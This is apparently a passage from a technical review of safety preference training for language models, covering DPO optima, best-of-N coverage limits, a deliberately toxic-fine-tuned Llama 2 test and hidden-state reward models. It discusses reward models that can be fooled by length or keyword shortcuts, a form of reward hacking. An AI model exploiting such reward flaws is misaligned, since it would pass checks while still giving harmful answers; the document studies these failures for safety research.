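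Chen and colleagues also rewrite the optimum in terms of $\alpha$, the share of annotators who prefer the better answer:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In Deng and colleagues' method, the reward model's preference confidence replaces $\alpha$. For the fake-ID pair, the optimal policy makes the refusal more likely than the other response if this confidence exceeds 55% at β = 0.1, or 95% at β = 1.5.

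In practice, however, the main obstacle is reaching the optimum. On one validation set, Llama 2 7B Chat ranked 40% of pairs correctly, or 53% after adjusting for answer length, while a perfectly optimised model would have a median accuracy of 99% over a range of β values. Chen and colleagues conclude that real training stops far short of the optimum, which weakens any argument that predicts a trained policy's behaviour from the formula.

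These results don't fully transfer to Deng and colleagues' setting. Their pairs come from the policy itself, so the two answers may start closer together in probability and change places more easily. A model can also become safer without reordering individual answers. Because a refusal can be worded in many ways, the model can refuse most of the time even if its single most likely answer is still harmful. Chen and colleagues also found that better ordering stops indicating better writing as training continues. Pythia's ranking accuracy and its GPT-4-judged win rate rose together at first, but once the weights had moved far enough from the reference, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

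### Whether the content stays the same

The best-known evidence that content stays stable under alignment comes from comparing models before and after it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) has the aligned model write an answer, then checks how the base model ranks each token of that answer given the same preceding text. A token counts as shifted if the base model ranks it below third. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) summarises the finding that most shifted tokens were stylistic. This fits the idea that alignment mainly selects among things the model could already write.

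In safety, though, one token can determine the whole answer. Suppose the base model opens with "Sorry" 5% of the time and the aligned model does so 95% of the time, and both continue identically after any given opening. In a 40-token refusal, only the first token's probability differs between the models. Yet the KL divergence between their distributions over whole answers is 2.65 nats, and most of the base model's samples are answers the aligned model rarely gives. The probabilities of most tokens can therefore stay the same even when the distribution over answers has changed enough to make re-ranking fail.

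Studies of DPO's dynamics give more direct reasons for doubt. Besides likelihood displacement, they describe a squeezing effect, in which probability concentrates on outputs the model was already confident about while preferred and rejected answers both become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this in Pythia-410M. The cause is the softmax function, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. Once two answers have diverged, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected answer's tokens in contexts that the preferred answer never reaches, so raising the preferred answer's tokens doesn't offset the effect there. For example, if three possible next tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a gradient step of size 1 against the least likely token changes them to 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. The most likely token gains probability and the middle one loses it, although no label concerned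 the middle one.

The same arithmetic partly supports Deng and colleagues. If the rejected token has probability 0.6, a step of the same size changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, so both alternatives gain. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes this argument for on-policy data in general. It argues that the policy tends to give its own rejected answers high probability, so pushing them down does less harm to other answers. A single round of sampling provides this benefit at the start of training. The benefit fades as those rejected answers become unlikely under the policy, because they are then like the rare tokens in the first calculation.

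Some movement is unavoidable even without these side effects, because reweighting answers in any direction shifts the distribution. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models only on human-written responses and gave more weight to those that people preferred. In all four settings, the models fitted the preferences better but covered human responses less well than models trained with equal weights. The hypothesis can only mean that the movement is small enough for the old samples to remain useful, which depends on the number and content of those samples.

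### What eight samples can contain

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures a policy's response coverage by the average number of samples it needs to produce an optimal answer. This number is $1/p$ averaged over prompts, where $p$ is the chance that a single sample is optimal. If any safe answer counts as optimal, a policy that answers a prompt unsafely 95% of the time needs 20 samples on average. Deng and colleagues use eight samples when they analyse the policy's outputs, and the probability that all eight are unsafe is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. Getting that below 1% would take 90 samples. When all eight are unsafe, the reward model can at best prefer the least harmful, and Xu and colleagues' filtering experiment suggests that such pairs substantially harm training.

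An average toxicity rate doesn't show how many pools lack a safe answer. Before training, 33.4% of the answers in Deng and colleagues' pools of eight were unsafe. If that rate were the same for every prompt, only one pool in about 6,500 would lack a safe answer, and a good reward model would nearly always find one. Yet the hybrid reward model's top-scoring answer was unsafe for 20.8% of prompts, and a separately trained 7B reward model's was unsafe for 16.2%. Scoring errors must explain some of this. Differences in the unsafe rate between prompts could explain much of the rest. If the policy is unsafe 95% of the time on three prompts in ten and 7% of the time on the others, the average is still 33%, but a fifth of the pools contain no safe answer. Counting such pools would show how much of the remaining toxicity a better reward model could remove.

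There is also a limit on how far selection can move the answers. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

where $\pi^{(n)}$ is the distribution of the best of $n$ samples. For eight samples the limit is $2.08 - 0.875$, about 1.2 nats. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is nearly so when every individual answer is improbable, as long answers are, but that the true divergence can be far smaller when a few answers dominate. By Lee and colleagues' identity from the previous section, a policy that is safe 5% of the time has to move at least $-\log 0.05$, or 3.0 nats, to become entirely safe on that prompt. The best of eight can't go that far, and rejection-sampling methods face the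 same limit in each round.

The 1.2-nat limit applies to the preferred answers in the data and doesn't bind the DPO-trained policy in the same way. DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, and what it learns on prompts with a safe sample may carry over to prompts without one.

Bigger pools are the obvious response, but they demand more of the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that sample from a reference policy and score the samples with an imperfect reward model. They measure coverage of a target policy by

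$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

which is 1 when the two policies match and grows as the target favours answers that the reference rarely gives. In the three-answer example, $C$ is 4.6 at β = 0.5 and 1.3 at β = 1.5. Dividing the pool size by $C$ gives a standard rough estimate of how many samples from the target the pool is worth: 1.7 out of eight in the first case and 6.2 in the second. Re-ranking is a good substitute for sampling where the policy has little to change and a poor one where it has much to change.

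Huang, Block and colleagues prove that for any such method there are cases in which the answers fall short of the target's true reward by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers. This can happen because a reward model with a low average error can still be badly wrong on rare answers. For example, its mean squared error is 0.01 if it scores 99% of answers perfectly and is off by a full point on the remaining 1%, which may be the refusals. They also show that best-of-N gets worse beyond some pool size, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer that the reward model overrates. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) assumes an accurate reward and finds no such penalty, but it also proves that best-of-N fails for some reward functions when coverage is poor.

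### The cost of sampling only from the starting policy

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound on the error of any learner that receives $n$ labelled pairs, all sampled from the starting policy. In the worst case, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one shrinks no faster than $C/n$, where $C$ now measures how well the starting policy covers the features that distinguish good answers (once this ratio is large, a cap that depends on the number of features applies instead). To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy's parameters, such a learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, provided each batch is large enough, because each update makes the policy a better source of data for the next. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes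 a hundred times as many pairs without fresh samples, but only about twice as many with on-policy DPO.

The theorem covers a simplified setting, in which fixed features determine the policy and labels follow the true preferences under the Bradley-Terry model. Deng and colleagues' method doesn't match this setting exactly, because their reward model also uses human labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. But those labelled pairs are fixed too, and scoring the same answers again adds no new human judgements. Re-ranking can extract more from the old data, but it is still limited by what that data contains.

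It may be possible to choose better first samples. The same paper constructs a sampler that picks informative answers instead of drawing them directly from the policy, and proves that training then converges in two rounds. This suggests that sampling rarely is less of a problem than sampling only the answers the starting policy produces.

Fresh sampling can also fail. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the base policy is unlikely enough to produce a correct answer, the number of reward queries needed grows exponentially with the answer's length, and that this holds well beyond policy-gradient methods. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a case in which on-policy training drives the probability of an optimal answer almost to zero while the average reward rises, even though the starting policy gives that answer at least one time in six. A KL penalty towards the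 starting policy doesn't prevent this, but repeatedly making the latest policy the new reference does. Xu and colleagues' rounds of DPO happened to include that step.

### The misaligned-model test

Deng and colleagues tested their method where the hypothesis should be weakest, on a Llama 2 model they had deliberately made unsafe by fine-tuning it on toxic conversations. Re-ranking with conservative DPO reduced average toxicity over three sets of harmful prompts and two safety classifiers by only about a twelfth, from 48.2% to 44.1%. Starting from a model with ordinary SFT, the same method reduced it by nearly a quarter, from 28.0% to 21.4%.

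The small gain from the toxic model was also uneven. On Do-Not-Answer, toxicity fell by 10.7 points when measured with the classifier Llama Guard 2. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, it fell by 1.2 points with Llama Guard 2 and rose by 1.6 with the other classifier, MD-Judge.

The researchers think the toxic model couldn't learn a useful order from its top answers because most of them received negative scores. The negative sign can't itself be the cause, because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between scores. Scores of −1 and −3 give the same 88% confidence as 3 and 1. The explanation makes sense if negative scores are a sign that the pools contained few safe answers, which is the coverage problem again. But the toxic fine-tuning may also have disturbed the hidden states that the reward model uses to score safety. And if the toxic model served as the reference, as the starting model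 usually does in DPO, the KL penalty would limit its improvement even with perfect coverage. Suppose the toxic model answers safely 5% of the time and the reward model prefers every safe answer to every unsafe one with 95% confidence. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the optimal model at β = 1.5 would answer safely only 27% of the time.

Deng and colleagues don't report a run of online DPO from the same toxic model, which would have helped to tell these causes apart. Without it, the test shows that the whole method works poorly on a badly misaligned model, but not that re-ranking works worse than fresh sampling there. Online DPO would also start with few safe answers.

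They advise running SFT on safe answers first and re-ranking afterwards. Arithmetic supports this advice, because if SFT raises the chance of a safe answer from 5% to 30%, the share of pools with no safe answer drops from 66% to 6%, and the optimum in the calculation above becomes safe 75% of the time instead of 27%. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a similar recommendation, based on its finding that DPO is highly sensitive to the model it starts from.

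The experiment supports the advice less than it seems to. Deng and colleagues present the SFT model as a variant of the toxic one, but its scores in all six columns, both before and after re-ranking, match those they report elsewhere for ordinary Llama 2 7B after SFT, so it was probably never misaligned. In that case, the experiment compares two different starting models and doesn't test whether SFT can make re-ranking work for a misaligned one.

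## Building the reward model from hidden states

Deng and colleagues score the answers for re-ranking with what they call a hybrid reward model, which has one linear classifier for each layer of the policy and a gate that combines their outputs. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its classifiers have about 131,000 weights in total, around 0.002% as many as the language model.

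### From an answer pair to a score

The researchers take labelled answer pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and run each answer, joined to its prompt, through the policy once. They keep the final token's hidden state at every layer, which for Llama 2 7B means 32 vectors per answer. The policy's weights stay frozen during this first fit, so a developer can compute the vectors once and store them. At two bytes per number, the vectors for both answers in all 83,400 entries would take about 44 gigabytes.

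The classifier for layer $\ell$ turns that layer's vector $h_\ell$ into a score, and the gate averages the scores with weights that sum to 1:

$$s_\ell = w_\ell \cdot h_\ell + b_\ell, \qquad R(h) = \sum_\ell g_\ell\, s_\ell, \qquad g_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}.$$

Deng and colleagues describe the gate only in words, and this is the simplest formula that fits their description. Training changes only the weights $w_\ell$, offsets $b_\ell$ and gate values $a_\ell$. If the gate values are the same for every answer, the model is a linear function of the layers' concatenated vectors, and the gate adds no power to tell answers apart. They write that the gate combines the scores "dynamically" and cite work on mixtures of experts, where gate values usually depend on the input. Such a gate could weight the layers differently for different answers.

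Training minimises a pairwise loss with a margin $\mu$, which the researchers set to 1:

$$-\log \sigma\big(R(h_c) - R(h_r) - \mu\big),$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the hidden states for the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose a model has three layers and gate values of 0, 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. If the preferred answer's layer scores are 0.5, 2 and −1, its reward is 1.05. If the rejected answer's are −0.4, −1 and 0.2, its reward is −0.62. The gap is 1.67, and the loss is 0.41, compared with 0.17 if there were no margin. The margin therefore keeps pushing apart pairs that the model already orders correctly.

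The paper calls the layer classifiers linear support vector machines (SVMs). A standard SVM for ranking pairs has a loss of $\max(0, 1 - \text{gap})$, which is positive when the gap is below 1 and zero otherwise. With $\mu = 1$, the hybrid model's loss equals $\log(1 + e^{1-\text{gap}})$, a smooth version of the SVM loss, so the name fits even though the formula looks like the ordinary reward-model loss from the first section.

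The margin also widens the gap between scores. If annotators prefer one kind of answer 75% of the time, the ordinary loss is lowest at a gap of 1.10, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts back to 75%. With a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.78, which converts to 86%. The order of the answers stays the same, so best-of-N selection is unaffected, but the change matters for any method that treats the converted score as a probability.

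The reward model is much smaller than the policy but large enough to memorise its training labels. Its 32 vectors contain 131,072 numbers in total, more than the number of pairs in the dataset. A linear function with that many weights can generally order every training pair correctly even if the labels are random, unless early stopping or a penalty on large weights prevents it. Accuracy on the training pairs is therefore not evidence that hidden states encode safety, and the reward model has to be tested on prompts it was not fitted to.

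### What the labels can teach it

To build the *PKU-SafeRLHF* dataset, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama models on Alpaca and used the smaller ones, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to write the answers. For each prompt they generated one answer at the default settings and ten more at a higher temperature, which makes sampling more varied, then chose good answers that were not too alike. Annotators labelled each answer as safe or unsafe and gave each unsafe answer one of three severity levels. They also compared the answers in each pair twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

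A safety reward needs the harmlessness comparison because the more harmful answer can be labelled more helpful. Full instructions for a crime, for example, are more helpful, in the narrow sense, than a refusal. But the harmlessness label only identifies the safer of two answers, and both may be harmful. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 43,452 pairs from the dataset and found that 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe. They kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which leaves at most about 7,700 pairs.

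That percentage is hard to reconcile with the dataset's labels. The accuracy figures that Ji and colleagues report for several safety classifiers imply that about 45% of the answers in their test set were unsafe. If the pairs had a similar mix, at most about 45% of the safer answers would be unsafe. Kumar and colleagues may have used a different subset, a stricter standard, or another of the dataset's preference labels. A developer can check the percentage for any subset by counting the safer answers labelled unsafe, because the dataset has a safety label for every answer.

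Pairs of two unsafe answers do less harm when training the reward model than in DPO, where Xu and colleagues found that removing them raised safety considerably. DPO makes the policy more likely to write the preferred answer relative to the other, whereas the reward model only learns which is worse. Such a pair can teach it about severity but little about the boundary between complying and refusing, which matters most when choosing among a policy's answers to a harmful request. With these pairs in the training data, a high score means only that an answer is safer than some alternative, not that it is safe.

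### Why the last token

Only the final token's vector can reflect the complete answer, but averaging all the tokens' vectors would also give every part of the answer some weight. Deng and colleagues compared the two approaches on Llama 2 7B by using each to pick one answer from several samples. The table gives the toxicity rates of the chosen answers, measured with the safety classifiers Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge.

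| Test prompts and classifier | No selection | Last token | Average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic red-team, Llama Guard 2 | 32.5% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| Anthropic red-team, MD-Judge | 56.6% | 35.7% | 59.0% |
| Do-Not-Answer, Llama Guard 2 | 31.9% | 22.1% | 21.5% |
| Do-Not-Answer, MD-Judge | 22.2% | 13.4% | 16.7% |
| Salad-Bench, Llama Guard 2 | 35.2% | 17.7% | 43.4% |
| Salad-Bench, MD-Judge | 68.3% | 43.4% | 77.3% |
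| RealToxicityPrompts, Llama Guard 2 | 16.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, MD-Judge | 65.9% | 42.3% | 53.5% |

Last-token scoring did better than averaging in seven of the eight rows. The researchers suggest that averaging brings in too much irrelevant information. That would explain a reward that had no effect, but on Salad-Bench the averaged reward raised toxicity by 8 or 9 points compared with no selection. A reward of pure noise would pick answers at random and leave toxicity unchanged, so the averaged reward must have given higher scores to some feature that is more common in unsafe answers. The same reward lowered toxicity on Do-Not-Answer, so the feature's link with safety varied between collections of prompts.

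The experiment is good evidence for scoring with the last token in Llama 2 7B, the only model it covers. It is weaker evidence against averaging in general, because the paper does not describe how the researchers fitted the classifiers in the averaging condition. Classifiers fitted to last-token vectors would be expected to fail when applied to averages. The experiment also leaves out the 13B model, which had the weakest results with last-token scoring.

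### Which layers to use

The case for using every layer is that safety may be easier to detect in some layers than others, and the developer doesn't know in advance which. The last layer's vectors determine the next token, so they may lack information about the answer's meaning that middle layers hold. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* describes another method for choosing safe responses, which uses intermediate layers.

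Deng and colleagues compared their combined score with scores from the last layer, a randomly chosen layer, and the best and worst layers for each sample. They used sets of four answers to prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and Anthropic's red-team collection. Their result for the last layer is unclear because they contradict themselves. They first report that last-layer scoring gave higher toxicity than the combined score, but in the next paragraph they write that the combined score is "strictly worse" than last-layer scoring for each category of unsafe content.

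The two statements can't both be true. If the combined score gave more unsafe answers in each category, it would also give more in total. The second statement can't refer to each category's share of the unsafe answers either, since the shares add up to 100% and can't all be higher. The most likely explanation is a slip in the second passage, which also describes the combined score as close to the optimal strategy. "Strictly worse than the best layer" would make sense there. Until someone repeats the comparison, though, it is unclear whether the gate is better than a single last-layer classifier. A developer can test this with little compute by fitting both to the same stored vectors.

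The best-layer result overstates how much a gate could achieve, because choosing the best layer separately for each sample requires already knowing the right answer. The researchers treat this result as an upper bound and take the gap below it as a sign of room for improvement, but part of that gap is luck that no gate could exploit. Suppose each of 32 layers picked one of four answers at random and independently, and only one answer was safe. For any given sample, there would be a 99.99% chance that at least one layer picked the safe answer. Real layers are far from independent, so the effect is smaller in practice. The best single layer, chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another, would be a fairer target.

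### Testing the reward before training

Best-of-N selection tests the reward model without changing the policy. The developer uses the reward model to choose among the policy's answers to new prompts, then counts the unsafe choices with a separate safety classifier. If selection barely reduces the number of unsafe answers, preference pairs built with the same reward model will also be poor, and there is little point in training on them.

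Deng and colleagues ran this test on three base models with no safety training. The averages below cover six results for each model, from three collections of prompts and two safety classifiers.

| Model | No selection | Best-of-N | Results that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.1% | 25.1% | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.1% | 14.4% | 6 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 38.4% | 36.3% | 4 of 6 |

The reward model picks up something useful in the two 7B models, where it removes 39% and 45% of the toxicity, but it removes only about 5% with the 13B model. On Do-Not-Answer, selection raised the 13B model's toxicity from 20.7% to 25.0%, as measured by Llama Guard 2. Supervised fine-tuning alone lowered its average toxicity to 25.0%, far below the average after selection.

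The researchers respond that a model's toxicity is not directly related to its size, and is even negatively correlated with it. This doesn't explain the result, because the 13B model was slightly less toxic than Llama 2 7B before selection, so its pools should have contained about as many safe answers. Unless the 13B model was much more likely than the 7B model to give mostly safe answers to some prompts and mostly unsafe answers to others, the reward model failed to pick out safe answers that were in the pools. The source of the training answers doesn't explain the result well either. Some came from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which could help the classifiers for that model, but none came from Qwen2.5, where the reward worked best.

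Two additions to the test would help locate the fault. The first is to count the pools without a safe answer, as the previous section suggested, because that count limits the possible gain. If a random choice from the pools is unsafe 40% of the time, a perfect choice 5% and the reward model's choice 19%, the reward model has achieved 21 of a possible 35 percentage points of improvement. The second is to run the 13B model's answers through Llama 2 7B and score them with the classifiers fitted to the 7B model. If toxicity then falls sharply, the pools were adequate and the fault lay in the 13B reward model.

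Accuracy on pairs can't replace this test, because picking the best answer from a pool is harder than ordering two. Suppose the rewards for safe and unsafe answers follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means two standard deviations apart. The reward model then orders 92% of safe-unsafe pairs correctly. In a pool of one safe answer and seven unsafe ones, however, the safe answer ranks first only 71% of the time, because any of the seven can outscore it.

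Errors by the safety classifier also affect the measured gain. On PKU-SafeRLHF answers, Ji and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 caught 87% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10.7% of safe ones. At those error rates, a true fall in toxicity from 40% to 20% would be measured as a fall from 41% to 26%. The measured gain would be about a quarter too small, provided the classifier has the same error rates on selected answers as on other answers. If the reward model and the classifier share a bias, the measured gain could instead be too large.

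### What a principal-component plot can establish

Deng and colleagues motivate their design with plots of hidden states from safe and unsafe answers. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. Projecting each vector onto these two directions reduces thousands of numbers to two, which can be plotted as a point. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers plotted 600 samples at each of four layers, and the safe and unsafe answers formed visibly different clouds. The clouds were further apart for the 13B model. Judging by the plots, the 13B reward model should have been better, but the 7B one did better in best-of-N selection.

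PCA doesn't use the safety labels, so its axes follow whatever varies most, which may be safety or something that happens to correlate with it in the sample. *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) cites the same problem in biology, where leading components often correlate with artefacts of the experiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, found that unsupervised methods for extracting a language model's knowledge from its hidden states seem to pick up whichever feature is most prominent instead.

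*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), however, reports that the top principal component often finds features resembling truth. But that method first subtracts the hidden states of one text in a contrasting pair from those of the other, which removes much of what they have in common, whereas Deng and colleagues projected the hidden states themselves. Even subtraction would leave any other regular difference between safe and unsafe answers, such as length or tone.

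Visible clusters in a plot of the hidden states are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful reward. In an example from *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, PCA on protein measurements from mice with and without Down syndrome shows no clear grouping, although other methods can tell the two groups apart. Similarly, if hidden states varied ten times as much with topic as with safety, the plot would show topics, but a classifier trained on safety labels could still find the safety direction.

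A further difficulty with Llama models is that a handful of entries in their hidden states are enormous, as Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B the largest is about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. If only some of the plotted vectors contain such entries, the entries will dominate the first principal component. In Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token of a text, so they shouldn't affect vectors from the last token. Comparing the lengths of the stored vectors would show whether any contain such entries.

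### Length as a possible shortcut

In examples from the two Llama 2 base models, Deng and colleagues noticed that unsafe answers tended to be longer and more complex than safe ones. Asked for a named person's credit card numbers, the 7B model invented a detailed list of cards, limits and expiry dates. The 13B model repeated the question, and both safety classifiers marked this answer as safe. A reward model that had learned only to prefer short answers would choose correctly between these two.

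Favouring short answers could account for a gain as large as the one measured. If half of a model's answers are short, and 20% of the short ones and 60% of the long ones are unsafe, the overall toxicity rate is 40%. A pool of eight almost always contains a short answer, so always choosing a short one would lower the rate to about 20%, a bigger drop than the hybrid reward achieved on Llama 2 7B. The published results don't rule this out, because the paper doesn't compare the hybrid reward with a rule that picks the shortest answer.

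The classifiers could pick up on answer length through the massive activations. In Llama 2 7B these appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break in a text. If the prompt contains neither a full stop nor a line break and the answer is a single sentence, the reward may be computed from the full stop that ends the answer. Its vector would then contain entries thousands of times larger than usual, and a linear classifier could detect one-sentence answers with hardly any training. This is conjecture, and it fails if the prompt template includes a line break or the final token is an end-of-text marker. It does show that a final-token vector can carry information about an answer's form that is unrelated to its meaning.

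Length bias is a familiar problem in conventional reward models. RLHFlow, an open-source project on preference training, includes code for a model called ODIN that aims to separate length from the rest of the reward. For a hidden-state reward model, a developer can start with three simpler checks:

- pick the shortest answer from each pool and compare its toxicity with that of the reward model's choice;
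- measure accuracy separately on held-out pairs in which the safer answer is the longer one;
- repeat best-of-N selection using only answers of similar length.

The second check is the most informative, because a reward model that depends on length will do worse than chance on those pairs, while one that detects harmful content should do nearly as well on them as on the others. If the reward model fails this check, the developer can use the stored vectors to refit the classifiers on pairs matched for length. Training the policy on the original scores would teach it to give short answers, which can still contain usable harmful instructions.

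## How hidden-state reward models compare with full reward models

In Deng and colleagues' best-of-eight test, the hybrid reward model reduced unsafe answers nearly three quarters as much as a separately trained 7B reward model did, with a tiny fraction of the weights. Several of the other researchers who have built reward models from hidden states report that theirs match or beat full reward models.

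The evidence comes from different kinds of test. Accuracy on held-out pairs is how often the reward model gives the better of two existing answers the higher score. Best-of-N selection measures the quality of the answers the reward model picks from a policy's own samples. The most demanding test is to train a policy with the reward and then judge its answers. Good accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't guarantee a safe policy, because the policy's own answers may differ from those in the pairs, and training can push the policy towards answers that the reward model overrates.

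### Five designs

*LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden states to improve an ordinary reward model instead of replacing it. Preference labels show which answer is safer but not by how much, and LEGEND estimates the size of the difference. To find a direction for safety in the hidden states of a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, the researchers collect a harmful and a harmless answer to each of a set of harmful questions. They subtract the last token's hidden state for the harmful answer from that for the harmless one, average these differences, and scale the result to length 1.

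The raw margin for a labelled pair is the distance between its two answers' hidden states along that direction. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the two hidden states differ by (2, 1), the raw margin is 2.0. Because these numbers are noisy, the researchers sort the pairs into ten equal groups and instead use margins from 0.1 for the lowest group to 1 for the highest. They then train the reward model with a loss like Deng and colleagues', except that the margin varies between pairs.

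SWIFT, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, replaces the full reward model. For each token $t$, it concatenates the vectors from all layers. One linear function of the result gives a reward $r_t$, and another, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, gives a gate value $g_t$. The answer's reward is the weighted average

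$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\, r_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

If three tokens have rewards of 0.2, 0.1 and 3 and gate values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the answer scores 2.43, whereas a plain average would give 1.1. The gate can give most of an answer's tokens very little weight, which may be why SWIFT works well with all the tokens while plain averaging failed in Deng and colleagues' experiment.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a step between the hidden state and the score. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions correspond to recognisable features of the text. The researchers select the 128 directions most disproportionately active for preferred answers, and another 128 for rejected answers. They measure how strongly the last token's hidden state points along each one, and a small network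 turns the 256 measurements into a score. By its stated dimensions, that network has about 132,000 weights, almost the same number as the hybrid reward model for Llama 2 7B. Training an autoencoder takes far more computation, so the researchers use published ones. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, they used autoencoders made for the pretrained models, because the public collections had none for the instruction-tuned versions.

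The other two designs come from overlapping groups at Peking University and are nearly identical. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* covers safety, and *Language Ranker* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers mathematics, coding and function calling. Both take the last token's hidden state at one layer, for the prompt and for each candidate answer, and compress these vectors to a lower dimension. A single transformer block then processes the vectors together, and each candidate's score is the cosine similarity between its output vector and the prompt's. This is listwise ranking, in which a candidate's score can depend on the other candidates. Zhang and colleagues also test a pointwise version that scores each candidate separately.

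A developer would have to rescale either design's scores before using them in Deng and colleagues' training method. The scores are cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, so two scores can differ by at most 2. With that limit, the Bradley-Terry formula would never give a preference confidence above 88%.

All the designs except LEGEND avoid running a second large network to score answers, but this saves less than their parameter counts suggest. At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 8 trillion operations to score a 500-token answer, while SWIFT needs about 270 million if the hidden states are already available. The policy also uses about 8 trillion operations to write the answer, so removing the reward model only halves the total. It saves an even smaller share of the time, because the policy writes token by token while a reward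 model processes the whole answer at once.

SWIFT also needs far more storage than the last-token designs if a developer saves the hidden states for training. For Llama 3.1 8B, each token has about 270 kilobytes of hidden states at two bytes per number. Guo and colleagues train on 48,000 answers per dataset. At 500 tokens per answer, the hidden states for one dataset would take up about 6.5 terabytes. The last token's vector at a single layer takes up only 8 kilobytes per answer.

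### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Feng and colleagues trained reward models of 410 million to 7 billion parameters with and without LEGEND's margins. The margins raised average accuracy across four reward models by 2.1 points on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and 2.3 points on SafeRLHF. The existing automatic method trains several reward models and averages their estimates of each margin. With three models, it raised accuracy by 1.9 and 2.6 points respectively, so the two methods were about equally accurate.

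LEGEND annotated the harmlessness data in 23 minutes, while three Llama 2 7B reward models took 276 minutes, but a single 410-million-parameter model took 25 minutes. When the final reward model was Llama 2 7B Chat, its accuracy on the harmlessness data was 75.0% with margins from a single reward model and 73.7% with LEGEND's margins.

In a side experiment, Feng and colleagues annotated the margins with Llama 2 13B, the model with which Deng and colleagues had weak results. All four reward models were less accurate than with the 7B annotator, and two were less accurate than with no margins at all. The 13B margins were also closer together, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the model separates harmless from harmful answers less clearly. Two groups have now found the larger model's last-token states less useful for safety, which makes it less likely that Deng and colleagues' result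 came from an error in their 13B run.

Safety Representation Ranking orders 88% to 90% of answer pairs correctly on average across three 7B models and three sets of harmful prompts, but the test is too easy. The researchers used example conversations to steer the models towards refusing or complying, then kept only safe answers that contained a word such as "Sorry" or "unable" and harmful answers that contained one such as "sure" or "certainly". A rule that looked for these words would order nearly every pair correctly, so the result doesn't show that the ranker detects harmful content.

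The baseline, a reward model built on the small 2019 language model GPT-2, was weak too. It averaged between 45% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. The choice of language model matters. When Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on Python problems, a reward model built on Llama itself selected correct programs 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for their GPT-2 reward model.

Liu and colleagues used stronger baselines. They trained four kinds of reward model from the same base model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. With Gemma 2 9B, SparseRM ranked 94.4% of SafeRLHF pairs and 90.2% of red-teaming pairs correctly. This was better than most of the baselines and about level with GRAM, a reward model that generates its judgement as text. All the reward models were trained on only 1,000 labelled pairs. Small networks on fixed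 features often do well with so little data, so a full reward model might outperform SparseRM if both were trained on the tens of thousands of pairs available in public datasets.

The autoencoder contributed little to SparseRM's accuracy on pairs. Accuracy on SafeRLHF was still 93.0% with 256 randomly chosen directions, and 94.7% with DenseRM, a version that uses the whole hidden state. Most of the information needed to order these pairs is therefore easy to extract from the hidden state in almost any form.

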